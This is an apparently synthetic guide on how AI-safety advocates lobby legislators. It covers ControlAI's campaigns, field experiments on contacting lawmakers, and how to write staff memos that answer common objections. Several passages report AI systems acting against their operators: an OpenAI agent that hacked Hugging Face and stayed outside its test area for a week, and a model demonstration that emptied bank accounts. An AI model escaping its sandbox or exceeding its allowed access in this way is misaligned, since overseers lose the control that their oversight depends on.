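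The forum reader who had worked in Washington in 2018 was more sceptical. He argued that offices hire staff partly for their skill at seeming to listen, so Akash should not make too much of their apparent open-mindedness. He agreed that building relationships was the more useful part of the work. If he is right, merely making another 50 staffers aware of the risk achieves very little, and advocates should not count it as success.

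Akash would do several things differently:

- **Bring a draft law.** Staff often asked for one when he described his idea of licensing the most advanced AI systems, and he had nothing to give them. He thought they took visitors with a draft more seriously. The sceptical reader agreed, and said staff get annoyed with people who bring them a new problem and expect them to solve it.
- **Write less.** His consultation response ran to more than 20 pages.
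- **Carry a one-page summary from the start.** He printed one only halfway through the trip. He also wished he had brought business cards, which people in Washington seemed to love.
- **Explain the plan to colleagues in writing.** He had consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance before he began, and one prominent figure told him not to go. Rumours then spread that he had acted without consulting anyone.

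The last point matters because Akash was approaching offices that other AI safety groups also hoped to persuade. A newcomer who makes a bad impression on those offices may make it harder for the other groups to persuade them.

### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

ControlAI met lawmakers for a more definite purpose, to get them to sign its statement. The statement distinguishes specialised AI, which it credits with helping growth and public services, from superintelligent AI, which it calls a threat to national and global security. A lawmaker who is enthusiastic about AI in hospitals can therefore still sign it.

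García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample and peers 35 per cent. She had to rework her explanation repeatedly to win the first few supporters. The number of supporters then grew steadily from about 10. Growth sped up at 40 or 50, and the total passed 100 by February 2026.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, puts the count at 125 as of 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of their data and commented on their draft, so their work is not an independent audit, though they disclose all of this.

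ControlAI describes its method as a funnel that runs from outreach to briefing, signature, public statement and then action in Parliament. Numbers fall sharply after the signature. lgonza's post credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence, so at most 20 of the 125 signatories, or about one in six, had made one. In March 2026 one supporter, Alex Sobel MP, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft and 11 MPs co-sponsored, would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. Backing it is much better evidence of commitment than a signature, but the group that did so was small.

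### Early figures from the US and Canada

Congress has been harder to reach in person. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, by lgonza's count. In the UK, nine out of ten introductory briefings were with a legislator. ControlAI's request is also different in the US, where it tells offices that the world needs to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Nobody has published a US conversion rate (the share of briefed legislators who then do what the advocate asked), and a rate for the prohibition request would not be comparable with the UK rate for signing the statement.

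In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The group's founder Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, at which he and a colleague testified. More than 30 MPs and senators later backed ControlAI's campaign for Canada to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligent AI, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. These early results suggest that lawmakers outside Britain will also agree to meet. It is much harder to tell whether the hearings would have happened without ControlAI.

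### Working out the conversion rate

García Martínez's one-in-three figure for the UK dates from May 2025. By May 2026, the rate was about 48.5 per cent, according to lgonza's post.

The post also says that the 125 signatories came from more than 160 meetings, which invites a different calculation:

125 signatories ÷ 160 meetings = 78 per cent

This is wrong because the two numbers measure different things. Some of the 125 signed without a briefing or before theirs began. lgonza's post attributes between 5 and 10 signatures to constituents' emails alone, and García Martínez says public statements by supporters drew in people whom ControlAI had not contacted. These signatures make the result too high. The 160 meetings include follow-ups and staff-only meetings, where there was no new legislator to win over. These lower the result, but not enough to cancel the first error.

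The 48.5 per cent figure covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and leaves out anyone who signed without one. ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 UK parliamentarians. Even if all 150 count towards the rate:

48.5 per cent of 150 ≈ 73 signatures

125 − 73 = 52 signatures from other routes

So roughly two in five signatories probably joined in some way that the conversion rate doesn't measure. An advocate who wants to know what a meeting achieves should leave them out of the count, though they still matter to the campaign and earlier briefings may have influenced them through colleagues.

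The rise from one in three to nearly one in two is harder to interpret. One in three of the first 70 lawmakers is about 23 signatures, so 50 of the next 80, more than 60 per cent, would have had to sign to reach 73. ControlAI may have got that much better at briefing, or lawmakers may have found it easier to say yes once 50 colleagues had done so. The rate could also have risen without the later meetings going any better, because some lawmakers whom García Martínez briefed in early 2025 may not have signed until that autumn. The two figures may also be based on different definitions, since she does not say in her post how she treated existing supporters.

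These rates also cover only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. Suppose an advocate emails 1,000 legislators, 200 accept and 97 sign. The conversion rate is 48.5 per cent, but fewer than one in ten of those she approached signed. The 800 who never replied are probably less interested, so she can't expect half of them to sign if she does meet them. ControlAI's 125 supporters are about 8.9 per cent of all UK parliamentarians, by lgonza's calculation. Introductions strengthen this selection effect, because supporters tend to suggest colleagues they think will be receptive.

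The rate also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Some people who accept a meeting about AI risk would have signed the statement if they had only received it by email. If 30 in every 100 would have done so, the briefing added about 18 signatures per 100 meetings rather than 48. Measuring the briefing's effect would require a comparison group, such as lawmakers the advocate picked at random to receive the statement without a briefing.

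The rate is still useful for planning. The earlier figure is probably the better one for a new group with no supporters, since it dates from when ControlAI was still little known. At one in three, 50 signatures would take about 150 first meetings and far more emails.

### Panels and demonstrations

A group event can reach dozens of people in an afternoon, but the speaker cannot adjust the explanation for each of them or easily ask each for something specific. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) used panels to bring House and Senate staff together on subjects they already covered. Its *September 2024 Hill Briefing on AI and Education* describes one where Green-Lowe moderated a discussion between four outside experts from a think tank, a trade association, a university and an education non-profit. Such a panel is a good way to meet education staff, but an indirect way to tell them about AI systems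 escaping human control.

Legislators on a panel tend to raise concerns they already have. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with experts and AI executives. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that members were concerned about chatbots handling government data, fake pornography, military uses and energy consumption. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how districts could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". An advocate could hardly have steered that conversation, but could have used the members' questions to decide which offices to contact next.

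Small informal groups keep more of the advantages of a private meeting. Oxford Martin School's *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* describes "pod briefings" in a room just off Westminster Hall, where researchers talked with whichever parliamentarians and staff came by. They adapted their explanations to what each visitor knew. They also met people they hadn't expected to, which rarely happens in meetings arranged by email.

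Demonstrations let people see an AI system for themselves, which may help with staff who know AI only through the chicken recipes. On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) brought research teams to the Rayburn House Office Building to show AI systems to Congress. Its press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), calls the exhibition unprecedented. The same month, CAIP announced a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis involving AI threats to emergency services.

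A demonstration the following year drew a stronger public reaction. On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, invited all House members to a closed session with AI models that lacked their usual safeguards. Student researchers sat with members at laptops. The organisers concealed the models' names, according to a POLITICO report that the committee posted. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said afterwards that the models had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb.

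Members said the session gave them new urgency about regulation, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" after briefly typing in questions. Few one-to-one briefings get a reaction like that. But members made these remarks on their way out of the room, and the remarks are closer to praise than to a shared draft or a bill. Members also had little chance to judge whether the instructions would have worked.

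The content of a demonstration also affects what legislators want to do afterward. Members saw how someone might use AI to plan a bombing or a school shooting, and Pfluger concluded that Congress should work with industry to keep children safe. That scenario doesn't involve an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, so an advocate mainly concerned about loss of control would need a different demonstration, or would have to make the connection in a later meeting.

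Developers also give demonstrations. Anthropic showed the same committee its Mythos model, and the chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said it found a vulnerability in a bank, emptied accounts and then fixed the flaw. Garbarino saw this as a reason to act soon, according to a release from the House Homeland Security Committee. He wanted testing and guardrails, but he also wanted government defenders to have access to such models, and he did not want development to slow down. An advocate who thinks development should slow down would do well to ask Garbarino's staff for a half-hour meeting while they still remember the demonstration.

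## What field experiments show about contacting legislators

A field experiment has a comparison group, which ControlAI's conversion rate lacks. Researchers join a real campaign, randomly choose which legislators the campaigners contact, and compare those legislators with the rest. The two groups differ only by chance before the campaign, so a large difference afterwards is probably due to the contact.

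Political scientists have run a modest number of field experiments on contacting legislators, mostly in US legislatures and on subjects such as school bullying and veterans' benefits. Some measured access, meaning whether an office agrees to a meeting and whom it sends. Others measured attention, meaning the time and work an office gives a subject, or stated support, such as a signature, a co-sponsorship or a post on social media. Only a few measured votes. An office can easily give one of these without the others. For example, a legislator may vote for a bill without ever having met the advocate behind it, and a chief of staff may listen to an advocate for half an hour and then do nothing.

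### Getting a meeting with someone senior

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal US campaign group, sought co-sponsors for a bill to ban a chemical by asking 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet its supporters from their districts. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman used the campaign to test whether political donors get better access.

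The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts. One randomly chosen office in each group received an email about a meeting with "local campaign donors", and the other two received the same email with the words "local constituents" instead. Everyone CREDO invited was in fact a donor.

Of the 64 offices that read about donors, eight (12.5 per cent) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 per cent). The exact ratio is uncertain because these counts are so small, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Counting legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff as well, the shares were 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. The donor label did not increase the overall share of offices that agreed to a meeting, which was about half in each group. Those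 meetings were usually with someone junior.

CREDO never claimed that its supporters had given money to the legislator in question. Offices may have hoped for a donation, or they may have taken the label as a sign that the group was serious, and Kalla and Broockman could not tell which. They also could not tell whether better access helped the bill. Only nine legislators co-sponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the email.

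An AI safety group with donors among its supporters could copy the wording, though AI companies and their investors probably have more donors to mention. Donors may not have this advantage with every kind of official. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five US states, where the clerks who handle such requests usually have no campaigns to fund, and did not find that donors got better treatment.

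Everyone in the CREDO trial was a constituent, so the trial cannot show how a group with no local supporters would fare. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes an exercise that comes closer to testing this. Michelle Chin and colleagues gave 69 congressional schedulers and senior staffers mock requests and asked them to fill a representative's diary. Requests from constituents did better than others, but requests from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, did not. The participants were not giving up real time, but a follow-up with 96 staffers also found that being a constituent mattered most.

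Legislators also respond differently to different constituents. In another trial that Magee describes, state legislators answered 60.5 per cent of emails about registering to vote from "Jake Mueller" and 55.3 per cent of those from "DeShawn Jackson".

### What a lobbyist's information adds

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures to test whether giving legislators good information in meetings wins their support. They found no sign that it did.

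The trial most like a briefing took place in the lower house of a southern state. A disabled veteran, who had once been an intern in the legislature and still attended its veterans' meetings, explained bills on veterans' affairs to legislators face to face. The researchers randomly chose which legislators he would brief and which four of 16 bills he would cover with each. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. The other three trials took place in a northern state and concerned funding for colleges and students.

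| Who lobbied | What legislators received | Legislators in the trial | Sign of support | Effect in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, 2016 | A briefing in person | 81 | Co-sponsoring a bill | −1.2 (2.1) |
| A college's own lobbyist, 2016 | A one-page research sheet by email | 210 | Posting on Twitter | −1.4 (1.4) |
| The same lobbyist, 2017 | The sheet by email and post | 206 | Posting on Twitter | −0.9 (1.7) |
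| President of a colleges' trade association, 2018 | An email with economic forecasts | 196 | Posting on Twitter | 0.0 (nobody posted) |

The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate. For the veteran's briefings, that range runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about three, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Camp and colleagues also had a staffer from the legislature's Veterans' Caucus give the same briefings to other legislators. They conclude that the information worked when it came from an insider, but their figures support this only weakly. Legislators co-sponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills that the staffer explained to them, compared with 16.3 per cent of those that nobody explained. Much of that difference arose because random assignment happened to give the staffer two bills that were already popular. After adjusting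 for this, the researchers estimated a gain of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be chance. A trial with the same staffer a year earlier found a gain of about 5 points, which is better evidence that legislators trust a neutral colleague more than a visitor. If they do, a fellow who works inside an office may persuade more people than an outside advocate with the same facts.

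We can learn less about briefings from the email trials. The college lobbyist asked every legislator to post in support, and only the research sheet varied. So his trials show that the sheet added nothing to the request, but not whether the request had any effect. Very few legislators posted, and some who said nothing in public may have helped in private.

Timing could also explain the results, because all the bills were already written and moving through the legislature. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while someone is drafting a bill, or over the few members who control its progress. Their trials could not test influence over those members well. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders regardless of random assignment, so the researchers had to exclude them, and the trade association's trial also excluded important committee leaders.

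The setting of a meeting may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbyists discussed an education budget item with legislative staff. Legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 percentage points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but not when the two met in the capitol. Advocates in Washington can make little use of this, because congressional gift rules generally stop registered lobbyists from paying for the meal.

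### Emails and calls from constituents

Constituents have done better than lobbyists in these trials, and the outcome was a vote.

Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire and randomly chose which state legislators would receive emails from its supporters. According to Magee, the trial covered 120 legislators, and those who received emails gave the policy significantly more support in two key votes. The size of the effect is less clear. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an online forum, gives it as 20 percentage points in the main text and 12 in a footnote. It also says each legislator received only about three emails, which seems less strange given that each represented only about 3,000 people. Bergan called the effect substantial and thought phone calls might work better, according to his paper's conclusion as reproduced in Better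 Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009).

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a 2011 experiment with phone calls in Michigan, on a bill that would make every public school adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm rang voters and read them a short script about Matt Epling, a pupil who had killed himself after older students assaulted him. It then offered to connect them to their legislator's office so that they could ask for a yes vote. The researchers randomly assigned 148 legislators to receive no calls, or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Legislators whose constituents called were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

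That is roughly one extra vote for every eight legislators contacted, or about 180 calls per extra vote at 22 calls each. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that more calls did not help further. He suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. The groups were small, though, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference between 22 calls and 65. It also did not test fewer than 22 calls.

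A friendly reply to a constituent is much weaker evidence of a legislator's position than a vote. Magee describes a study in which researchers sent all 100 US senators letters for and against immigration, several weeks apart. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done for immigrants when they answered a supporter of immigration. They could tailor their replies without lying by choosing which parts of their record to mention.

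### The yield of ControlAI's email tool

ControlAI also asks supporters to write to politicians using a tool on its website. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. lgonza's post reports that the UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and estimates that these emails alone produced 5 to 10 signatories, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

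This looks weak compared with the Michigan result. If all 10,000 emails had gone to the 650 members of the House of Commons, each would have received about 15, not far below the smallest number targeted in Michigan. Yet 5 to 10 signatures would represent only about 1 per cent of MPs.

Several differences help explain the gap. Michigan's legislators faced a vote on a bill, whereas MPs can ignore a request to sign a statement. A live caller is harder to overlook than an email, and bullying is a familiar issue. lgonza's figure is also a judgement about why particular people signed, made by writers with ties to ControlAI. There was no control group of MPs who received no emails, so some of the 5 to 10 might have signed anyway. The count also leaves out any MPs whom the emails made more willing to accept a briefing. The tool seems to produce few signatures, but it may help advocates get meetings,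 an effect nobody has measured.

Campaigners also have to persuade supporters to write. In *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops*, Baron, Foos and colleagues (2021) tested emails from the People's Vote campaign, which opposed Brexit. The emails urged supporters to lobby MPs who disagreed with them. Whether supporters were sent an email made more difference than what it said.

Wording can still reduce the number of people who act. Magee describes a climate campaign's trial with about 100,000 people, in which some emails warned readers that climate change threatened their own health or food. These warnings made readers more worried about the climate but cut the number who signed a petition by 13 to 15 per cent. The researchers thought that frightened people became less generous with their time. Warnings of extinction may not have the same effect, but a group that emails them to supporters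 can cheaply test a second version on half its list.

### Offering research instead of a request

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to the free help that Hall and Deardorff described. Staff of their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, first ask a congressional office what it is already working on, such as opioid addiction. They then find researchers who study that subject and arrange meetings and follow-up work. For the trial, the team chose at random which offices would get this support.

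Legislators who received free help from researchers in one trial introduced 23 per cent more bills that refer to research evidence, according to Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), an article by one of the trial's designers. For an office that would otherwise have introduced ten such bills, that is about two more. Staff also said they valued research more highly, though they may have felt obliged to say so after receiving the help.

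The main outcome here is attention, since a bill can cite research without being more likely to pass. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that bills containing research terms such as "longitudinal study" were 65 per cent more likely to get out of committee. That figure does not come from the experiment, and it may reflect staffing, because a well-staffed office may both write more careful bills and be better at getting them out of committee.

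AI advocates can copy only part of this method. Crowley's researchers do not lobby, and *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021) stresses that they supply evidence on specific legislation without giving opinions. An advocate who wants a licensing law cannot hide that opinion from the office for long, but can still start with the office's own priorities. A member who worries about attacks on hospitals' computers may welcome an introduction to someone who tests whether AI models can carry out such attacks.

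### What staff think voters want

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that the staff systematically misjudged their own constituents' views on major policies. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate.

If experienced staff misjudge constituents' views on familiar issues, they are probably guessing about AI. That is a good reason to bring a poll to a meeting, and some experimental evidence supports it. In a trial that Magee mentions, researchers surveyed 10,690 people and gave state legislators the results to see whether knowing their constituents' views would change how they voted. Magee lists constituent surveys among the tactics that get results.

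Those legislators, however, learned about their own voters, while the YouGov poll that ControlAI shows to MPs covers the whole country. A legislator can believe that the country wants an AI regulator but that their own constituents do not. Estimates for each constituency would address that doubt. They would cost more, but may be worth buying for a few important offices.

### From state bills to advanced AI

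In an experiment described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email US state legislators about AI policy. They compared stories with expert information and found that the two engaged legislators about equally well. Clicking on a link doesn't mean a legislator will support a law, so the finding is more useful to an advocate writing a first email than to one seeking votes.

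To judge any effect beyond attention, advocates have to extrapolate from experiments on other subjects. The Michigan effect would probably shrink most in Washington. A congressional office typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, so 22 calls over two weeks would have been about 1 per cent of the total. Bergan also expected smaller effects on well-publicised issues where the parties have taken sides. In 2023 few legislators had a fixed position on AI safety, as with his anti-bullying bill, but the resemblance is weaker after the Hugging Face breach and President Trump's public opposition to regulation. A call asking for a yes vote also works only if the legislator has a vote to cast. Lieu's Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November 2026, so calls to most House offices could at best have produced co-sponsors.

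The discouraging results on lobbyists' information may also apply less well to AI. Most state legislators already understand what a tax cut for disabled veterans is, so a briefing can add only details. The staff who asked Akash what a large language model was had far more to learn, but they were also less able to check what he told them. Camp and colleagues note that in one standard model of lobbying, legislators largely ignore information from people whose goals they consider extreme, and they may well see a group seeking to ban superintelligence that way. Information should count for more if legislators can verify it or expect to deal with the same lobbyist again. That favours documented incidents over predictions, and CAIP's quarterly visits over a single meeting. The experiments don't directly support repeat visits, since legislators who got the college lobbyist's sheet in both years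 were no more supportive than those who never got it, but two mailings are a weak test of an ongoing relationship.

*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress takes about 2.2 million messages from constituents, with a plausible range from 810,000 to 17 million. Its author scales up the state results by population, then doubles the answer because Congress gets more attention. At the author's valuation of volunteers' time, that many messages would cost $58 million. The author assumes that every message adds a little more influence, but in Michigan 65 calls had no more effect than 22. If that pattern holds in Congress, a group with a few thousand willing callers would do better to spread them across many offices shortly before a vote than to concentrate them on a few.

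## Writing a FAQ memo for staff

A memo is unlikely to win over an office by itself, judging by the college lobbyist's research sheet in Camp and colleagues' trials. But an already interested office needs something to work from after the advocate leaves, because someone will have to explain the idea to colleagues who missed the meeting.

### What staff do with a memo

Staff mostly use a FAQ memo by repeating what it says to others. García Martínez found that parliamentary staff filter and condense information for their MPs. In a congressional office, a legislative assistant who likes a proposal may get two minutes with the legislative director, who may then mention it to the member on the way to a vote. The assistant will probably be the only one who reads past the first page, so that page has to make sense on its own. Each entry should also give the answer before the reasons, so that a reader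 who stops early still has something to pass on.

Staff also use memos to prepare a legislator for awkward questions. A member who has signed a statement about extinction may have to defend it to a reporter who finds the idea absurd. The memo should therefore word each question the way people in the office would ask it. For example, a question that members will hear many times should appear as "What about China?" rather than under "international competitiveness", where people are unlikely to look for it.

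An office deciding whether to support a bill needs to know what the bill would require and who opposes it. Green-Lowe reports that "What does group X think about your policy?" was one of the most common questions in CAIP's meetings. An advocate who knows that a trade association objects should say so in the memo, since the staffer will probably find out anyway. Sources matter most in the memo because most staff can't judge a technical claim about AI themselves but can check whether a cited document supports it.

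The memo ends with a request, which should be something the member can do. Staff may well forward the memo to a company's lobbyist for comment, so the advocate should write nothing that would be embarrassing to defend to that lobbyist.

### Three documents compared

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* for new members of the 119th Congress and their staff. It is a reference card that defines 11 terms, such as "model weights", summarises recent bills and voluntary commitments, and lists seven kinds of risk. The staff who asked Akash what a large language model was would have found it useful. But it contains no answers to objections and no requests, so an office that agreed with it would have no next step except to email the contact at the top.

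The guide also went out of date within a week. The institute published it on 13 January 2025 with a summary of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January. The guide also gives no source for one of its most alarming claims, that researchers used an AI system to identify 40,000 chemical weapon compounds, so a staffer can't find out whether anyone made or tested them.

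CAIP's "Responses to Common Policy Objections" is part of Green-Lowe's 2025 appeal to donors. He usually answers each question first, which is good, but then continues for several paragraphs. The questions also suit donors better than staff. A donor choosing between groups might ask why CAIP doesn't push for a ban on superintelligence research, or why it doesn't settle for easier bills. A House staffer is more likely to ask what the bill would do to employers in the district. Among the main entries, only the one on China could go into a staff memo without much rewriting. No entry covers what other groups think, although people who visited Congress for CAIP were repeatedly asked about this.

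The third example, *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026), comes from a volunteer. It consists of a four-page leave-behind and a one-page card for the advocate to use during the meeting. They use material from ControlAI and from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

The leave-behind opens with a paragraph headed "Bottom line" and ends with recommended next steps. The first is to request a briefing, which any member can do. The next is to direct the Defense and Homeland Security departments to treat the development of superintelligence as a national security threat, which no member can do alone. The replies to objections are all on the advocate's card and not in the four-page leave-behind, so the staffer who has to answer those objections the next day won't have them.

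A better leave-behind would put Torres's opening paragraph, three or four of the replies and one ask on a single page, with the incidents and polls behind it. The choice of replies should depend on what the office raised in the meeting. The objections below come up often. ("Just program it safe" is another, but it needs a longer answer than a memo has room for.)

### "China won't stop"

This objection holds even if nobody in Beijing is reckless. If a US law delayed each new American model by a few months and Chinese developers used the time to catch up, the most capable systems would belong to companies that US law doesn't bind, and nobody would be safer.

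Green-Lowe gives three replies. The first is that a treaty will be easier to negotiate if the US has rules of its own. The second is that CAIP's model bill would make the largest data centres improve their security and check their customers, which he thinks would slow the flow of technology to China more than audits would slow American companies, though he doesn't estimate either effect. The third is that an AI system whose goals conflict with human values would be a disaster for both countries, so neither would gain by building it first.

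He supports this with a comparison of probabilities. Let A be the claim that China is behaving responsibly, in which case it is in America's interest to do the same. Let B be the claim that a superintelligence built without adequate safeguards would still adopt its makers' values, and C the claim that China is so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it overtake. In his view racing makes sense only if B and C are both true, and he thinks that much less likely than A. He gives no numbers, but suppose B and C each have a 10 per cent chance and are independent:

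0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

Even a modest chance of A is larger than that. But a staffer who thinks AI systems usually turn out well might put B at 80 per cent and C at 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. So the argument works best on people who already believe AI is hard to control. It also depends on the delay being three weeks. If the US prohibited superintelligence and China did not, the US would wait indefinitely and China would have as long as it needed to overtake.

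A memo that asks for a prohibition therefore needs to explain how countries would check on each other. Torres suggests tracking AI chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. This is plausible, though no treaty has tried it. The precedents in Torres's documents are less helpful. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and Torres reports that 91 countries endorsed a declaration on AI risks in New Delhi in February 2026. Neither agreement stops anyone from training a model. Torres also writes that START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, worked during the Cold War. But the two countries signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up, and it didn't take effect until 1994.

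On this evidence, the reply is good enough for a short mandatory audit but much weaker for a ban that only one country adopts.

### "Regulation will kill innovation"

A thoughtful opponent will say that rules may protect the large developers they were meant to restrain, because those companies can afford lawyers and start-ups can't. The opponent will add that delay harms people nobody can identify, such as patients who would have benefited if an AI system had helped discover a drug sooner.

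Torres, in *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, replies that the rules would cover only the most powerful systems, and that safety regulation is why people trust medicines, board aircraft and accept nuclear power stations near cities. The point about scope is useful, but the comparisons may backfire, because drug approval takes years and many people in Congress blame regulation for how few reactors the US has built. A staffer who worries about innovation may well cite nuclear power as an example of the harm regulation does.

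The memo is more convincing if it says who would pay and how much. Under CAIP's model bill, for example, a chip wholesaler would have to report only if it sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on a podcast that some models then in training cost around $1 billion (In Good Company, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, 2024). If an audit cost $10 million, which is only a guess, it would add 1 per cent to that. A delay for testing could easily cost the company more than the audit, so the memo should also say how long testing would take.

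Torres also cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans supported safety rules even if they slowed AI development. The poll may reassure a member who worries about voters, but it doesn't measure how much the rules would slow development. Advocates should also admit in the memo that the reply about scope has a limit, because a ban on superintelligence would stop some innovation on purpose. Supporters of a ban have to argue that the risk justifies the loss.

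### "They're just hyping it"

When the head of an AI company says that its products could end civilisation, he is also telling investors that the products are extremely powerful. He may also welcome regulation if it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Staff therefore have good reason to be suspicious of both his warnings and his support for regulation.

García Martínez answers that many of the people giving warnings don't profit from them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. This is a good reply, but it shows only that these people are probably sincere, not that they are right. Torres adds that executives who wanted investment would play the risks down. That argument is much less convincing, since investors may take a warning as a forecast of enormous profits.

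Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* also invites the objection, because five of the six people it quotes under the heading about who is sounding the alarm run companies that develop AI. The sixth is Hinton. An advocate who expects the office to be sceptical should put him first and could leave out most of the others.

Since July 2026, advocates have had a better answer that relies less on anyone's predictions. OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, and gained little by doing so. According to LaCasse, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called both the test that led to the attack and the company's reported response "reckless", and sent OpenAI 16 questions. A sceptic can still say that a successful hack is good advertising, and that hacking a website is very different from causing human extinction. The breach shows that developers can lose control of a system, but not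 how bad the consequences could become.

### "The board will stop it" and "We already have laws for that"

Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and a company that causes a disaster may face lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of its customers. Hacking and fraud are illegal whether or not the culprit uses AI. UK officials likewise maintain that existing rules already regulate AI, according to Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI*.

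The usual reply about boards is to ask, as García Martínez does, whether they always prevent harm. Torres adds that OpenAI's board tried to slow the company down and lost within days. The board did dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. But the directors said they dismissed him because he had not been candid with them, so a staffer who remembers the episode may object to Torres's example.

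The breach is a better example because a board can't stop something that the company's staff haven't noticed. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent was outside its test area for a week before the company realised, and by then the FBI already had a report of the incident.

Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that no federal law required AI developers to guard against existential risks or to do any safety testing before releasing a model. Congress had still not passed one by late November 2026. Lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after the damage, which is little use if the damage is very large. Green-Lowe's narrow claim is safer than Torres's more memorable line, "A restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer," because any lawyer could list obligations that developers do have, in California for instance. The claim that developers face no rules is also hard to square with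 June 2026, when an export-control directive took two of Anthropic's models offline.

Some members may also need persuading that protecting constituents is their job. They can easily reuse a line from the law professor Spencer Overton, who spoke at the House roundtable in April 2026. According to SecurityWeek, he told members that constituents were looking to them, not to companies, to "step up and protect them".

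### "There's nothing we can do"

García Martínez heard this from people who pointed out that governments haven't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. The point is serious because social media companies were fewer and easier to find than the people who may one day run powerful AI models, and legislators still struggled to control them.

Torres agrees with the example but uses it to argue that governments should act earlier this time, because they struggled after waiting until the products were everywhere. Many capable AI systems are already in use, however, so governments can only act earlier on the next ones. Torres adds that countries have banned biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. These bans show that governments can refuse a technology, but not that everyone will comply, since the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological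 weapons and then ran a large secret programme.

A staffer who sounds defeated may care less about history than about what one office can do. Hawley didn't need a vote to send OpenAI a letter with a deadline of 1 October. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, asked the heads of AI companies in a letter whether they had kept their voluntary promises on security. Such letters can't force anyone to change, but they put questions on the record and take an office a few days' work.

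A government that isn't ready to restrict anything can still usefully prepare. Green-Lowe pointed out that the US had no list of its data centres. If it decided to halt some AI development, he thought it would need at least several months to hire experts and find out who owned the chips. Asking for a register is a modest request, and it answers the complaint that nothing would work.

### "It's only a tool"

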